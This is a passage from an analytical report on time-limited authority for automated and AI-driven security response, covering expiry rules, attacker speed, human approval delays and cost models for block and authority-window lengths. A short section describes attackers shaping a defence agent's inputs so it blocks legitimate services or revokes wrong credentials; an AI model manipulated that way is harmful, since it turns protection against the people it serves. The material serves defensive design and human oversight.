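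The account doesn't show that the 30-minute limit let the attacker back in. Finn doesn't state which restrictions were in force ten hours later, and lists several other automatic blocks without giving times. A restriction to normal behaviour might not have stopped the script anyway, because it arrived through an incoming web request that used a file planted during the original exploit. The account is also the vendor's own description of its product's success.

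A single 30-minute restriction would have ended more than nine hours before the script ran, so only a much longer one, or a renewal, could have covered the next stage. The analysts' extension counts as a renewal, but it came after the malware had arrived.

### Keeping the action but starting no new ones

Under this rule, the first laptop stays isolated after 06:00, but the system takes no new containment action until someone renews its authority. If the alert was correct, the second laptop the intruder is using stays connected until then.

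Attackers sometimes come back through other routes on the same day. Microsoft describes an attack in which intruders used a stolen account to try to encrypt devices remotely, about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account, and the attempt failed on the devices Defender protected. Later that day the intruders tried again with other stolen accounts, and Defender contained those too. If Defender's authority to act had lapsed in between, the block on the first account would not have stopped the others.

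If the alert was false, the harm depends on who notices. The sales manager will call the help desk soon after finding that the laptop doesn't work. No one inside the company is in a similar position to notice the block on the supplier's address, so whenever an action lapses, the system should send the accountable person a list of the actions still in force and how long each has been in place.

### Falling back to approval

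The fallback rule also leaves the laptop isolated, but the system keeps working on new alerts. It needs a person's approval for actions it could previously take alone, until the accountable person renews its permissions. At 06:20 the system would prepare to isolate the second laptop and ask an analyst to confirm.

The nuisance of approving each action after a lapse also gives the accountable person a reason to renew, change or withdraw the authority instead of putting off the decision. Teams should still let the system read data without approval. If someone had to approve every log query, the system would stop finding the attacks it was meant to refer to a person.

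If an attentive analyst is on duty, a lapse loses a few minutes when the alert is true and may prevent an outage when it is false, since the analyst can refuse the action. If nobody is there, a true alert gets no response. Darktrace (2022) describes such a case in a customer's network in August 2022. The customer had set Darktrace's response software to human confirmation mode, in which a person must approve each action.

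An internet-facing device came online on 10 August and received thousands of failed login attempts over the next five days. At midnight on 15 August, someone logged in from an address associated with scanning the web for targets. At about 06:07 the device downloaded a ZIP file from an unusual site, and by 06:36 the software had proposed blocking its outgoing connections. The block did not take effect, probably because nobody was at work to approve it. At 06:59 the device downloaded XorDDoS, malware that recruits machines for attacks that flood other sites with traffic. The malware then tried to connect to its operators, but the customer's firewall seems to have stopped it. The customer quarantined the device by hand at 08:54.

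Darktrace argues that in automatic mode its software would have blocked all outgoing connections for an hour and "entirely prevented" the attack. That claim goes too far. The intruder had probably been inside since midnight. A one-hour block from 06:36 would have stopped the download at 06:59, but it would have ended at 07:36, more than an hour before the customer acted. After 07:36, the outcome would have depended on whether the intruder tried again and whether the software blocked the device a second time. The case is stronger evidence against relying on a person's approval at dawn than it is for an hour being long enough.

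### Choosing a rule for each action

A team doesn't need one expiry rule for everything. For an action already in force, the choice between undoing and keeping it depends on how likely the alert was to be true and on who would notice a mistake. Undoing it is cheaper on average if

$$p\,H < (1-p)\,c\,D.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the alert was true, and $H$ is the expected harm from releasing a real intruder before anyone contains them again. The hourly harm from a wrongful containment is $c$, and $D$ is how many hours it would last after the lapse before someone noticed and ended it.

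Suppose the laptop alert is 90% likely to be true, a wrongly isolated laptop costs £50 an hour, and the sales manager would get it released within three hours. Keeping the laptop isolated then costs at most £15 on average ($0.1 \times 50 \times 3$). Releasing it would be cheaper only if an intruder then did less than about £17 of damage, which is unlikely, so the laptop should stay isolated.

For the supplier's address, suppose the alert is 50% likely to be true, lost orders also cost £50 an hour, and nobody would notice a mistaken block for three weeks. Keeping the block would then cost £12,600 on average. This block should end by itself, because releasing a real attacker's address would probably do much less harm. A determined attacker can switch to another address anyway.

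These figures are invented, and $p$ is the hardest to estimate. Microsoft puts its confidence in automatic containment at 99% or higher, which would favour keeping most actions. But trackr.live points out that this is the detectors' design target, not the false-positive rate on any particular network, and Microsoft has published no such rate for its wider deployment. A team can better estimate $p$ from its own record of past isolations.

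How to handle new actions after the authority window closes is a separate decision. If an analyst is on duty, the better default is to require approval for new actions, since this keeps the system useful and adds a check. If nobody is on duty, requiring approval has the same effect as starting no new actions, except that unanswered requests build up.

### Temporary containment first, lasting changes later

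In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on securing AI systems that nobody fully understands, Dykstra (2026) proposes a way to combine speed with approval. The defence agent may carry out rapid temporary containment alone, but an operator must confirm any persistent policy change. Accountable people decide in advance which actions belong in which group, and the agent can't reclassify them while running.

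The agent blocks the supplier's address at 02:30 for four hours and drafts a permanent firewall rule for an operator to consider. Only the operator can make the block permanent, by confirming the rule, so if nobody answers, the block ends at 06:30. A longer block needs more evidence to justify it, so the same action is acceptable as an emergency measure but not as a standing rule.

Dykstra would also have the system keep a register of what it has not verified, such as gaps in the logs behind a containment decision. An unknown may be tolerable during an emergency but not in long-term operation, so entries can expire too. The operator considering the permanent rule would see that the agent blocked the address based on, say, one server's logs, and could check the others before agreeing.

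The paper does not specify how long a "temporary" action may last. An agent could also make a lasting change without confirmation by imposing a new four-hour block whenever the old one ends. To prevent this, the team can count repeated actions against the same target and require a person's decision after, for example, the third.

### Durations in existing products

Several widely used products already limit how long the effects of their automated actions last, though few tie that limit to a human decision. fail2ban, a free tool that reads login records and bans addresses after repeated failures, sets a default ban duration in its standard configuration file (copy on git.ari.lt). Wazuh, a free security platform, leaves the choice to the operator. Its *Incident response* distinguishes stateful responses, which reverse themselves after a set time, from stateless ones, which run once and are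 not reversed. *Blocking SSH brute-force attack with active response*, also from Wazuh, works through an example of a stateful block, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses the same duration in its guide.

Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a commercial automation with two timers, one for isolations that an administrator must approve and one for automatic isolations. Check Point recommends leaving the approval option off. How long Microsoft Defender's containment lasts depends on what it has contained.

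| Action | How long it lasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| fail2ban bans an address | 10 minutes by default | git.ari.lt |
| Wazuh blocks an address after password guessing | 180 seconds in the example | Wazuh |
| Check Point isolates a device automatically | 1 day by default | Check Point |
| Defender contains a user automatically | Ends by itself "in the next five days" | Microsoft |
| Defender contains a device or an address | Until a person releases it; no automatic end stated | Microsoft |

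The longest fixed duration in the table is 480 times the shortest, largely because the actions have different purposes. A three-minute block slows down someone guessing passwords, who needs thousands of attempts, but isolating a laptop with an intruder on it for three minutes would be useless. A team should not reuse the default for one kind of action on another. The right length for each depends on how fast attackers move and how soon a person can respond.

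The settings are also easy to get wrong. One of Wazuh's examples shows that a block with no timeout is stateless, so if an operator forgets to set one, the block does not end by itself. Wazuh's *Additional information* explains how to block repeat offenders for longer, using 10, 20 and 30 minutes as an example. These values are in minutes, while the ordinary timeout is in seconds, so an operator who enters 600 for a repeat offender, intending ten minutes, gets ten hours.

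fail2ban can lengthen its bans for repeat offenders as well, up to a maximum that the operator sets. As MyNixOS lists among its options, it can also add a random amount of time, which makes it harder for an attacker to wait for the exact moment a ban ends. In both tools the software extends the block without asking anyone, so this isn't renewal. For addresses that guess passwords this hardly matters, but the same mechanism on laptops or employee accounts would let a repeated false positive lock someone out for longer each time.

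### Attackers who want to be blocked

An attacker may try to make the defence system act against the people it protects. Dykstra describes how someone who shapes the signals an agent receives could cause it to block a legitimate service, revoke the wrong credentials or take an action that hides the attacker's real path. Panigrahi and colleagues add that an attacker may provoke a response just to learn what the system can do. Both papers offer arguments and cite no incidents, so they show that these attacks are plausible but not how often they happen.

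An effect lifetime only partly protects against an attacker who triggers bans on purpose. Suppose an attacker gets access to a guest network at the supplier's office and guesses passwords from there until the defence bans the office's internet address. If the whole office shares that address, the ban locks out the supplier's staff too. When the ban ends after ten minutes, the attacker can trigger another. Keeping the office blocked for an hour takes six ten-minute bans, or three if the bans grow from 10 to 20 to 30 minutes.

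Both fail2ban and Wazuh let the operator list addresses that the software must never block. Putting the supplier on that list prevents the lockout, but it also lets an intruder who has broken into the supplier's network guess passwords without interruption. It is safer to let the system slow traffic from listed addresses and alert a person, who can decide whether to block them.

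## How fast attackers move and how fast people answer

At 02:10 the software isolates the sales manager's laptop, and the head of the SOC arrives at 06:00. If the software had lacked authority to act, an intruder would have had nearly four hours undisturbed on the network. How much an intruder could do in that time depends on attack speed, and security companies publish new figures for it every year. The figures measure different parts of an attack, so 22 seconds, 29 minutes and three days can all be correct.

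### Attack speed in the 2026 reports

Four companies that investigate break-ins supply most of the numbers. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to their move to a second machine. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents and measures how long attackers took to steal data. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

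All four companies sell detection or response services, and short attack times help sell them. SANS also cautions that each company's statistics reflect the cases it happens to see.

| Stretch of the attack | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine | 29 minutes | Average for criminal groups | CrowdStrike |
| First access to a second machine | 27 seconds | Record | CrowdStrike |
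| First access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Median | Sophos |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest cases | Palo Alto Networks |
| Start of attack to data theft | 78.8 hours | All attack types; mean or median not stated | Sophos |
| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds | Median | Kutscher |
| Start of attack to detection | 3 days | Median | Sophos |
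| Start of attack to detection | 14 days | Median | Kutscher |

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average is 65% faster than the year before, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. A few slow intrusions can raise an average, so more than half of the attackers may have needed less than 29 minutes.

After reaching the second machine, attackers often go for Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds a network's accounts and permissions. Whoever controls it can log in almost anywhere on the network. If the intruder on the sales manager's laptop took the median time Sophos reports, the attempt would come at about 05:30, half an hour before anyone arrives.

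The two figures for data theft differ by a factor of more than 60, and much of the gap comes from which cases they count. Sivesind (2026) explains in *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that the 72 minutes describes the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Sophos' figure of 78 hours covers all its cases. A team that plans for 78 hours will be too late for the quick attacks, which automated response is meant to stop.

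The 22-second figure measures how quickly criminals who specialise in breaking in pass the access to another group, which steals data or plants ransomware. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the figure mostly reflects an arrangement between criminals, and the damage comes later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. Kutscher still advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because a more dangerous group may already have its tools in place.

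For ransomware, the closest figure in these reports is the time from the start of an attack to its detection. Sophos' median was three days across all types of attack, with two days for customers whose networks the company already monitored and five for those that called in its incident-response team. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), encryption may finish in under five minutes, so defenders have to contain the attack while the attackers are still preparing.

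Some thefts don't involve a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the period to June 2026, describes a group that phones employees, takes over their accounts and copies data from online applications. The group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports another intrusion in which the theft began within four minutes of first access. These are extreme cases, but they show why the permitted actions should include suspending an account. Isolating laptops would not have stopped the first group, because it didn't need a laptop to copy the data.

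At the other extreme, Mandiant's median time to detection was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. An hour's lapse in the system's authority to act makes little difference when an intruder stays for four months.

All these times are measured from when the attacker gets in, but a defence system can act only after it detects something. In Sophos' cases, data left the network 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack, so no authority window would have helped, however long.

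### Attacks run by AI agents

Most of the figures above describe 2025, and attackers have since made more use of AI agents. Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases for the year to October 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports an NCSC warning of 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers use agent software written for testing defences. The NCSC says these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little, but are noisy and so easy to detect. It gave no figures for how fast they work.

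Timings are available only from tests. Sivesind reports that in some of Palo Alto Networks' simulated AI-assisted attacks, the attackers stole data after 25 minutes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on practice networks. On a model of a company network, the attacker took full control of 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes, or one every 23 minutes on average. This was the second session on that network. In the first, the attacker took six machines in about five hours, so if the second session built on the first, the real pace was slower.

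The same tests also included AI defenders. On the company network, one defender used a 30-minute head start to search the logs and block the usual routes between machines, but the attacker still took 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes. On a larger military network, a defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines for nearly seven hours, whereas the attacker had taken eight in a run without a defender. There were too few runs to tell how often a defender wins, but a fast response may still fail, as it did on the company network.

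These tests date from April 2026 and probably understate what attackers can do now. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### How long people take

There is much less public data on how fast defenders respond. Incident responders can reconstruct attackers' movements from traces in hundreds of networks, but analysts' response times are recorded in each organisation's own ticketing system. People cite a target instead, the "1-10-60" rule. *The 29-Minute Breakout* (Hacklido, 2026) describes it as requiring a team to detect an attack within one minute, investigate it within 10 and fix it within 60. If the steps run one after another, a team that only just meets the target finishes after 71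 minutes, well past the average breakout time.

People can take longer to respond in real cases. In Darktrace's XorDDoS case, the customer quarantined the device 2 hours 18 minutes after the software proposed a block. This is one incident chosen by a company that sells automatic blocking, so it isn't evidence of the usual delay.

Software accounts for far less of the delay than people do. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) timed automatic blocks on a decoy server at a median of 0.78 seconds, though a few took as long as 16 seconds. These figures exclude any time needed to notice the attacker, because the clock starts with the blocking routine. Having an AI model judge the alert first adds a few seconds. In simulations in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), one model took 0.9 seconds per alert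 and another took 6.1. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* finds that human decisions and approval workflows typically take up most of the response time.

Many systems process logs in batches, which can delay a response before any analyst sees an alert. Canale compared processing logs continuously with processing them every five minutes and every hour. The median time to detect an attack rose from 3 seconds to 260 seconds and then to 2,330 seconds, almost 39 minutes. With hourly batches, an attacker could reach a second machine before anyone is alerted.

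Attackers also tend to arrive when people answer slowest. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, local time, though 70% of all hours fall outside a working week of 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday. The night-time peak is clearer, since 37% of the 321 attacks with a known start time began between 11pm and 3am, which is only 17% of the day. The quietest hours were between 6am and noon, when a SOC is usually best staffed.

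An organisation therefore needs its own measurements, with nights and weekends kept separate from office hours. For each alert, it can record when someone acknowledged it, when they decided what to do and when the containment took effect. Kang and colleagues judge human oversight by the 95th percentile of the time it takes to override the system, which only one case in 20 exceeds. This is a better guide than the median. Suppose an on-call analyst answers 18 of 20 night calls within ten minutes and sleeps through the other two until morning. The median is under ten minutes, but the 95th percentile is hours, which is how long an attacker would have on either of those two nights.

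Few teams get enough night calls to estimate the 95th percentile of answer time reliably. A team that gets ten a month will have only one call in the slowest 5% after two months. Unannounced test calls at 3am would add data and show whether the phone number still works.

### What waiting for approval does to an attack

Canale ran the most direct comparison, simulating 73 attacks on a computer network modelled on Google's published designs. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert before any response. Under the other, an AI model isolated whatever it judged malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed alerts it judged benign and passed the rest to a person.

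| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| The model acts alone when confident | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automation was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. Canale attributes the shortfall to alerts the model wrongly closed. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, so the 20-minute difference between them is not necessarily the time automation saved on any one attack. About two of the model's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 1.3 of 14 actions a day.

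The simulation let the model both isolate machines and dismiss alerts, but these are separate permissions. A team can let the model isolate machines for a limited time and leave dismissing alerts to people, although Canale's comparison did not include that combination. The simulation also drew its human delays from an assumed distribution for working hours. At night the human policy would have been slower, and perhaps no better at catching attacks.

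*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) approaches the problem with a formula. The defence prevents harm if detection and containment together take less time than the attacker needs. If harm arrives at an average rate $\alpha$, detection at an average rate $\gamma$, and containment takes a further fixed time $m$, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm prevented}) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha + \gamma}\, e^{-\alpha m}.$$

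The fraction is the chance of detecting the attack before it does harm. The exponential is the chance that the harm still has not happened after the extra delay $m$. In the paper's example, harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. The defence prevents harm 83% of the time if containment is immediate and 46% if it takes another 30 seconds.

Few attacks on a company network do their damage in 50 seconds, but the formula also works for slower ones. If an attacker takes 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, as CrowdStrike reports, and detection takes one minute on average, immediate containment keeps the attacker on the first machine 97% of the time. Waiting 20 minutes for approval reduces this to 49%, and waiting 90 minutes to 4%.

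These percentages are only illustrative. The formula assumes that the attacker is equally likely to move at any minute, whereas real intruders work through stages. An attacker who has reached a second machine also may not have done serious harm yet. Defenders had far more time in older estimates. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) cites work by Cohen in which a skilled attacker had an 80% chance of success if the response took ten hours and almost none if it was immediate.

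Delay also allows more evidence to come in. *OpenSec* (2026) tested how AI models handle incidents in which some of the evidence is planted. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action after seeing 27% of the episode, and Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70%. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the models tested, but that rate was 45%, far too high for unsupervised use. Newer models have since replaced both, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of waiting from their other differences. Still, a person who takes 20 minutes to respond may be using some of that time to avoid a mistake.

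### Where a time limit slows the response

A time limit doesn't slow automated defence during the authority window, whether it is acting on the first machine or a later one. This matters most for decisions that Ghanem says can't wait for a person, such as slowing a burst of password guesses or quarantining a machine that is sending data out. Any delay to a later action within the window comes from another restriction, such as a cap on the number of isolated machines.

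Renewal need not interrupt containment either, provided the system sends the request early enough. If it sends the request at 05:00 for authority that expires at 06:00, the accountable person has an hour to answer while containment continues. If it sends the request at 06:00, it has no authority to act until the person answers. If a team let the system continue while a request was pending, an unanswered request would extend its authority indefinitely.

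After a lapse, new actions have to wait for a person, and the harm from this delay depends on the expiry rule. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

An attacker has stolen an administrator's password and reaches a new machine every five minutes. The software may isolate machines, but only the analyst may disable the administrator's account, which would end the attack. This example assumes that isolation always works and that the one-hour window opens at the first alert.

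If each action needs approval and the analyst answers after 20 minutes, the attacker takes four machines. With the one-hour window and an analyst who answers after 90 minutes, the attacker takes none in the first hour. If the system may start no new actions once the window closes, the attacker takes six machines in the remaining 30 minutes.

The figures of six and four can't be compared directly because the second analyst is much slower, so the table gives the number of machines lost under each arrangement with the same analyst.

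| Arrangement | Analyst answers after 20 minutes | Analyst answers after 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 4 | 18 |
| One-hour window, then no new actions | 0 | 6 |
| One-hour window, then earlier isolations are undone as well | 0 | Up to 18 |

With the slow analyst, the window saves 12 machines. Undoing the isolations when it expires can let the attacker take all 12, because the attacker still has the password and may still have a program on each of them. Returning to human approval also lets the attacker take six machines in this case, because nobody is there to approve anything until minute 90.

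The number of machines lost depends heavily on the attacker's pace. At one machine every 23 minutes, as in the practice company network, an attacker would capture one machine, or perhaps two, during the half-hour gap. If each captured machine instead took over another every five minutes, the number would double each time, and one captured machine at the start of the gap would become 64 by the end.

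## Setting the length of the window

A gap in the software's authority gives an attacker time to take more machines. Longer authority windows mean fewer gaps, but they also let the software do damage for longer under an outdated permission. Similarly, a longer effect lifetime keeps a real intruder out for longer, but it does the same to an innocent user blocked by mistake. Two small models can help a team choose both lengths, though they come from no published source and their numbers are invented.

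### How long one action should last

Suppose the system blocks a large supplier's connection because it seems to be carrying an attack. Four quantities decide how long the block should last if nobody reviews it:

- $p$ is the probability that the alert is true, say 0.8.
- $a$ is the harm per hour that a live attack would do without the block, say £50,000.
- $b$ is the cost per hour of the block, mainly lost orders, say £2,000. The company pays this whether or not the alert is true.
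- $m$ is the rate at which a live threat ends by itself, for example because the attacker gives up on this route. A rate of 0.5 per hour means that the threat lasts two hours on average.

After $t$ hours, the probability that the block is still holding back a live attack is $p\,e^{-mt}$. The exponential is the share of real attacks that have not yet ended, which is 61% after one hour and 14% after four. At that point the block saves $p\,a\,e^{-mt}$ per hour on average and costs $b$ per hour, so it is worth keeping as long as

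$$p\,a\,e^{-mt} > b.$$

The best effect lifetime $T^*$ is the moment when the two sides become equal:

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(pa/b)}{m} \quad \text{if } pa > b.$$

If $pa$ is less than $b$, the block costs more than it saves from the first minute, and the system should not impose it without a person's approval. In the example, the block initially saves £40,000 an hour, 20 times its cost, and $T^*$ is about six hours. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

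| Change to the example | Best effect lifetime |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 hours |
| The alert is only 20% likely to be true | 3.2 hours |
| A live attack does twice the harm | 7.4 hours |
| The block costs £20,000 an hour | 1.4 hours |
| The threat lasts 20 hours on average ($m = 0.05$) | 60 hours |

An alert that is probably false still justifies a block of more than three hours, because an attack would do 25 times as much harm per hour as the block. Because the harm enters the formula through a logarithm, misjudging it by a factor of two changes the lifetime by only 1.4 hours. But the lifetime is proportional to $m$, so misjudging $m$ by a factor of ten makes the lifetime ten times too long or too short.

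The effort should therefore go into estimating $m$, which varies widely. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* contrasts ransomware that finishes within minutes with campaigns that spread through a network over days, and recommends matching the span of logs analysed to the threat. Some detection software already has a related setting. In Canale's simulated system, the risk score of an account or machine halves every six hours without new signals. If threats ended at that rate, $m$ would be 0.12 and the lifetime would be 26 hours. But the half-life is a design choice about how fast evidence fades, and real attackers may stay much longer.

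### What a faster reviewer changes

The formula for $T^*$ doesn't include how soon a person reviews the block, because the lifetime matters only if it ends before anyone has reviewed the block. Faster review makes such cases rarer but doesn't change the right decision in them.

To see this in the mathematics, let $G(t)$ be the probability that nobody has reviewed the block after $t$ hours. A lifetime of $T$ hours then saves, on average,

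$$V(T) = \int_0^T G(t)\,\bigl(p\,a\,e^{-mt} - b\bigr)\,dt.$$

$G(t)$ multiplies the whole bracket, so it can shrink the saving at any moment but cannot turn a saving into a loss. The best $T$ is still the moment when the bracket reaches zero. The next table gives the total saving for the original example. Review times in the last column follow an exponential distribution.

| Effect lifetime | Nobody ever reviews the block | Review takes one hour on average |
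|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £29,500 | £19,500 |
| 6 hours | £64,000 | £24,700 |
| 24 hours | £32,000 | £24,700 |

The block saves less when there is a reviewer, because the reviewer would have stopped the attack soon anyway. A 24-hour lifetime instead of a six-hour one wastes £32,000 if nobody ever looks, but less than £2 if someone looks within an hour on average. A one-hour lifetime is expensive in both cases. A team with good reviewer cover should therefore choose a longer lifetime when in doubt, while a team without it needs to get the length right.

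This result depends on people reviewing at the same speed whatever the lifetime is. If analysts put off looking at a block because it will hold until tomorrow, a longer lifetime also slows the review.

### An attacker who waits

Isolating the sales manager's laptop cuts off an intruder's program but leaves it installed, so the threat is still there after two hours. This means $m$ is close to zero and $T^*$ has no upper limit. If the first hour of isolation did more good than harm, so does every later hour, and the laptop should stay isolated until someone reviews it. The same applies to an attacker who waits for the block to end.

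Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, reached a similar conclusion about software that has handed a decision to a person. If the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the person is equally likely to answer at any minute, the software has no reason to take the decision back later, because each minute of waiting is like the one before. A deadline makes sense when the harm accelerates or the person becomes less likely to answer.

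The harm from isolating a laptop can grow faster the longer the isolation lasts. A sales manager can go without a laptop for a morning with little harm, but not for the last week of the quarter. Lending the manager a spare reduces $b$ without letting the intruder back in. The timer is still useful if it alerts a second person when the first hasn't responded, instead of releasing the machine.

### When the software can catch the threat again

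A short time limit can be acceptable even against a threat that never goes away, if the software quickly detects the threat again after the action lapses. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, designed such a scheme for worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Some worms spread faster than staff could inspect machines, and software for detecting unknown worms raised many false alarms. The scheme isolates every suspicious machine, releases it after a fixed time even if nobody has inspected it, and isolates it again if the alarm returns.

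If the detector flags a free machine at rate $\lambda$ and each isolation lasts $T$, the share of such machines in isolation at any moment is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda T}{1 + \lambda T}.$$

Zou and colleagues simulated a worm similar to Slammer, which spread across the internet in January 2003, among 75,000 vulnerable machines. The detector took five seconds on average to flag an infected machine, and each isolation lasted ten seconds. By the formula, two thirds of infected machines were isolated at any time, so the worm spread at about a third of its normal speed. A healthy machine triggered two false alarms a day, so it lost about 20 seconds of connection daily.

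The researchers then tripled the isolation time and made detection three times slower. The formula gives the same share as before, but the worm spread slightly faster because the number of infected machines grew noticeably during each isolation. The approximation works best when isolation is short compared with the time the outbreak takes to grow.

Suppose the software takes ten minutes on average to recognise the program on the sales manager's laptop, and each isolation lasts four hours. The laptop is then isolated 96% of the time, and the intruder has about ten minutes between isolations. That is less than the average time to reach a second machine, though the fastest attackers need only seconds. The system also needs an open authority window each time it isolates the laptop. A worm can be detected when it scans for victims, but a human intruder can avoid detectable activity after the release,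 so a team should rely on recapture only for threats that can't do harm without being detectable.

### How long the authority should last

The second model concerns the authority window, whose length is $W$. If renewal comes $g$ hours after expiry on average, and a new window opens only then, the system lacks authority for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{g}{W + g}.$$

If a person renews the system's authority an average of 20 minutes after it lapses, the system cannot act on its own 4% of the time with an eight-hour window and 25% of the time with a one-hour window. But a shorter window limits the duration of faults, such as a permission that now covers the wrong server. A fault that nobody notices until renewal lasts for half the window, $W/2$, on average.

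The number of renewals matters too. A security team might run 12 automated workflows, such as isolating laptops, disabling accounts and blocking addresses, each with its own window. The table shows how many renewals the team would need if the windows ran around the clock and every renewal came on time.

| Window | Time without authority, renewal 20 minutes late | Average life of an unnoticed fault | Renewals a day, 12 workflows |
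|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 30 minutes | 288 |
| 4 hours | 8% | 2 hours | 72 |
| 8 hours | 4% | 4 hours | 36 |
| 24 hours | 1.4% | 12 hours | 12 |

If each renewal takes five minutes, 288 renewals a day would take 24 hours of staff time, and 36 would take three. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for authorisation too often leads tired users to grant broad, persistent permissions, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, finds that referring more actions to a tired reviewer can make the outcome less safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum review load per person and per level of risk, and that they slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers when requests exceed it.

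The $W/2$ figure holds only if the person renewing notices every fault. If they catch only half of the faults at each renewal, the average fault survives one extra window, so with eight-hour windows it lasts 12 hours instead of four. A one-hour window can be worse than an eight-hour one if people renew the shorter one without looking but would check properly for faults with the longer one.

### Balancing renewals against faults

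A team willing to put rough prices on both sides can calculate a length. Let $K$ be the cost of one renewal, including staff time and the expected harm from any gap. Let $f$ be the number of unnoticed faults that arise per hour and $c$ the harm that one does per hour. The average cost per hour is

$$\frac{K}{W} + \frac{f\,c\,W}{2},$$

and it is lowest when

$$W^* = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{f\,c}}.$$

If a renewal costs £30, one fault arises every 30 days and a fault costs £500 an hour, $W^*$ is 9.3 hours and the average cost is about £6.50 an hour. A one-hour window would cost £30 an hour and a 24-hour window just under £10. The square root makes this formula, too, less sensitive to its inputs, since quadrupling the cost of a renewal only doubles the best length.

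More powerful permissions usually have a larger $c$, so their windows are shorter. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) applies a similar principle by penalising an agent for each minute it holds extra authority, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

Faults can also develop gradually, as when a detector becomes less accurate because the company's software changes. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates an "autonomy time", the average period an AI system can run before its quality falls below an acceptable minimum:

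$$T_{\text{auto}} = \frac{\text{best achievable quality} - \text{minimum quality} - \text{allowance for complexity}}{\text{rate of decline}}.$$

The allowance for complexity grows with the number of choices the system makes. Suppose 90% of isolations are correct at best, the minimum is 80%, the allowance is two points and accuracy falls by one point a week. The system can then run for eight weeks on average before it reaches the minimum. Random variation would take it below the minimum sooner in more than half of cases, so a careful team would check after perhaps four weeks.

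Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, not on a security team. Still, the example suggests that slow decline is a poor reason for renewing every eight hours. A check every few weeks can deal with it, while the eight-hour window guards against sudden changes such as a server migration.

A small team may be unable to renew anything several times a day. It could tie the authority window to an existing quarterly review of access rights, but an unnoticed fault would then last more than six weeks on average. The team would have to rely almost entirely on effect lifetimes and action limits to contain the harm.

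### Asking for renewal early

Most of the gap disappears if the system asks before the window closes and the new window starts when the old one ends. Suppose reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $r$ minutes and the system asks $L$ minutes early. The probability of no answer by the deadline is $e^{-L/r}$, and in those cases the wait lasts another $r$ minutes on average. The expected gap per window is therefore

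$$r\,e^{-L/r}.$$

If replies take 20 minutes on average and the system requests renewal an hour before the window ends, the gap in authority averages one minute. For an eight-hour window, requesting early rather than at expiry cuts the share of time without authority from 4% to about 0.2%, with no extra renewals.

The exponential distribution underestimates long delays when people are on call at night. Suppose one request in ten reaches someone who sleeps through it for four hours. Asking an hour early still leaves a three-hour gap in those cases, which brings the average gap to 19 minutes per window, or 3.8% of the time. That is about half of the 8% that the team would lose if the system asked only at expiry, but far more than the 0.2% expected under the exponential distribution.

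Reply times also depend on how the request arrives. Scerri and colleagues ran software assistants for a research group and found that people took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. Decisions about giving a presentation took about two days. A lead time based on daytime replies at a desk will be far too short for someone reached by phone at 05:00.

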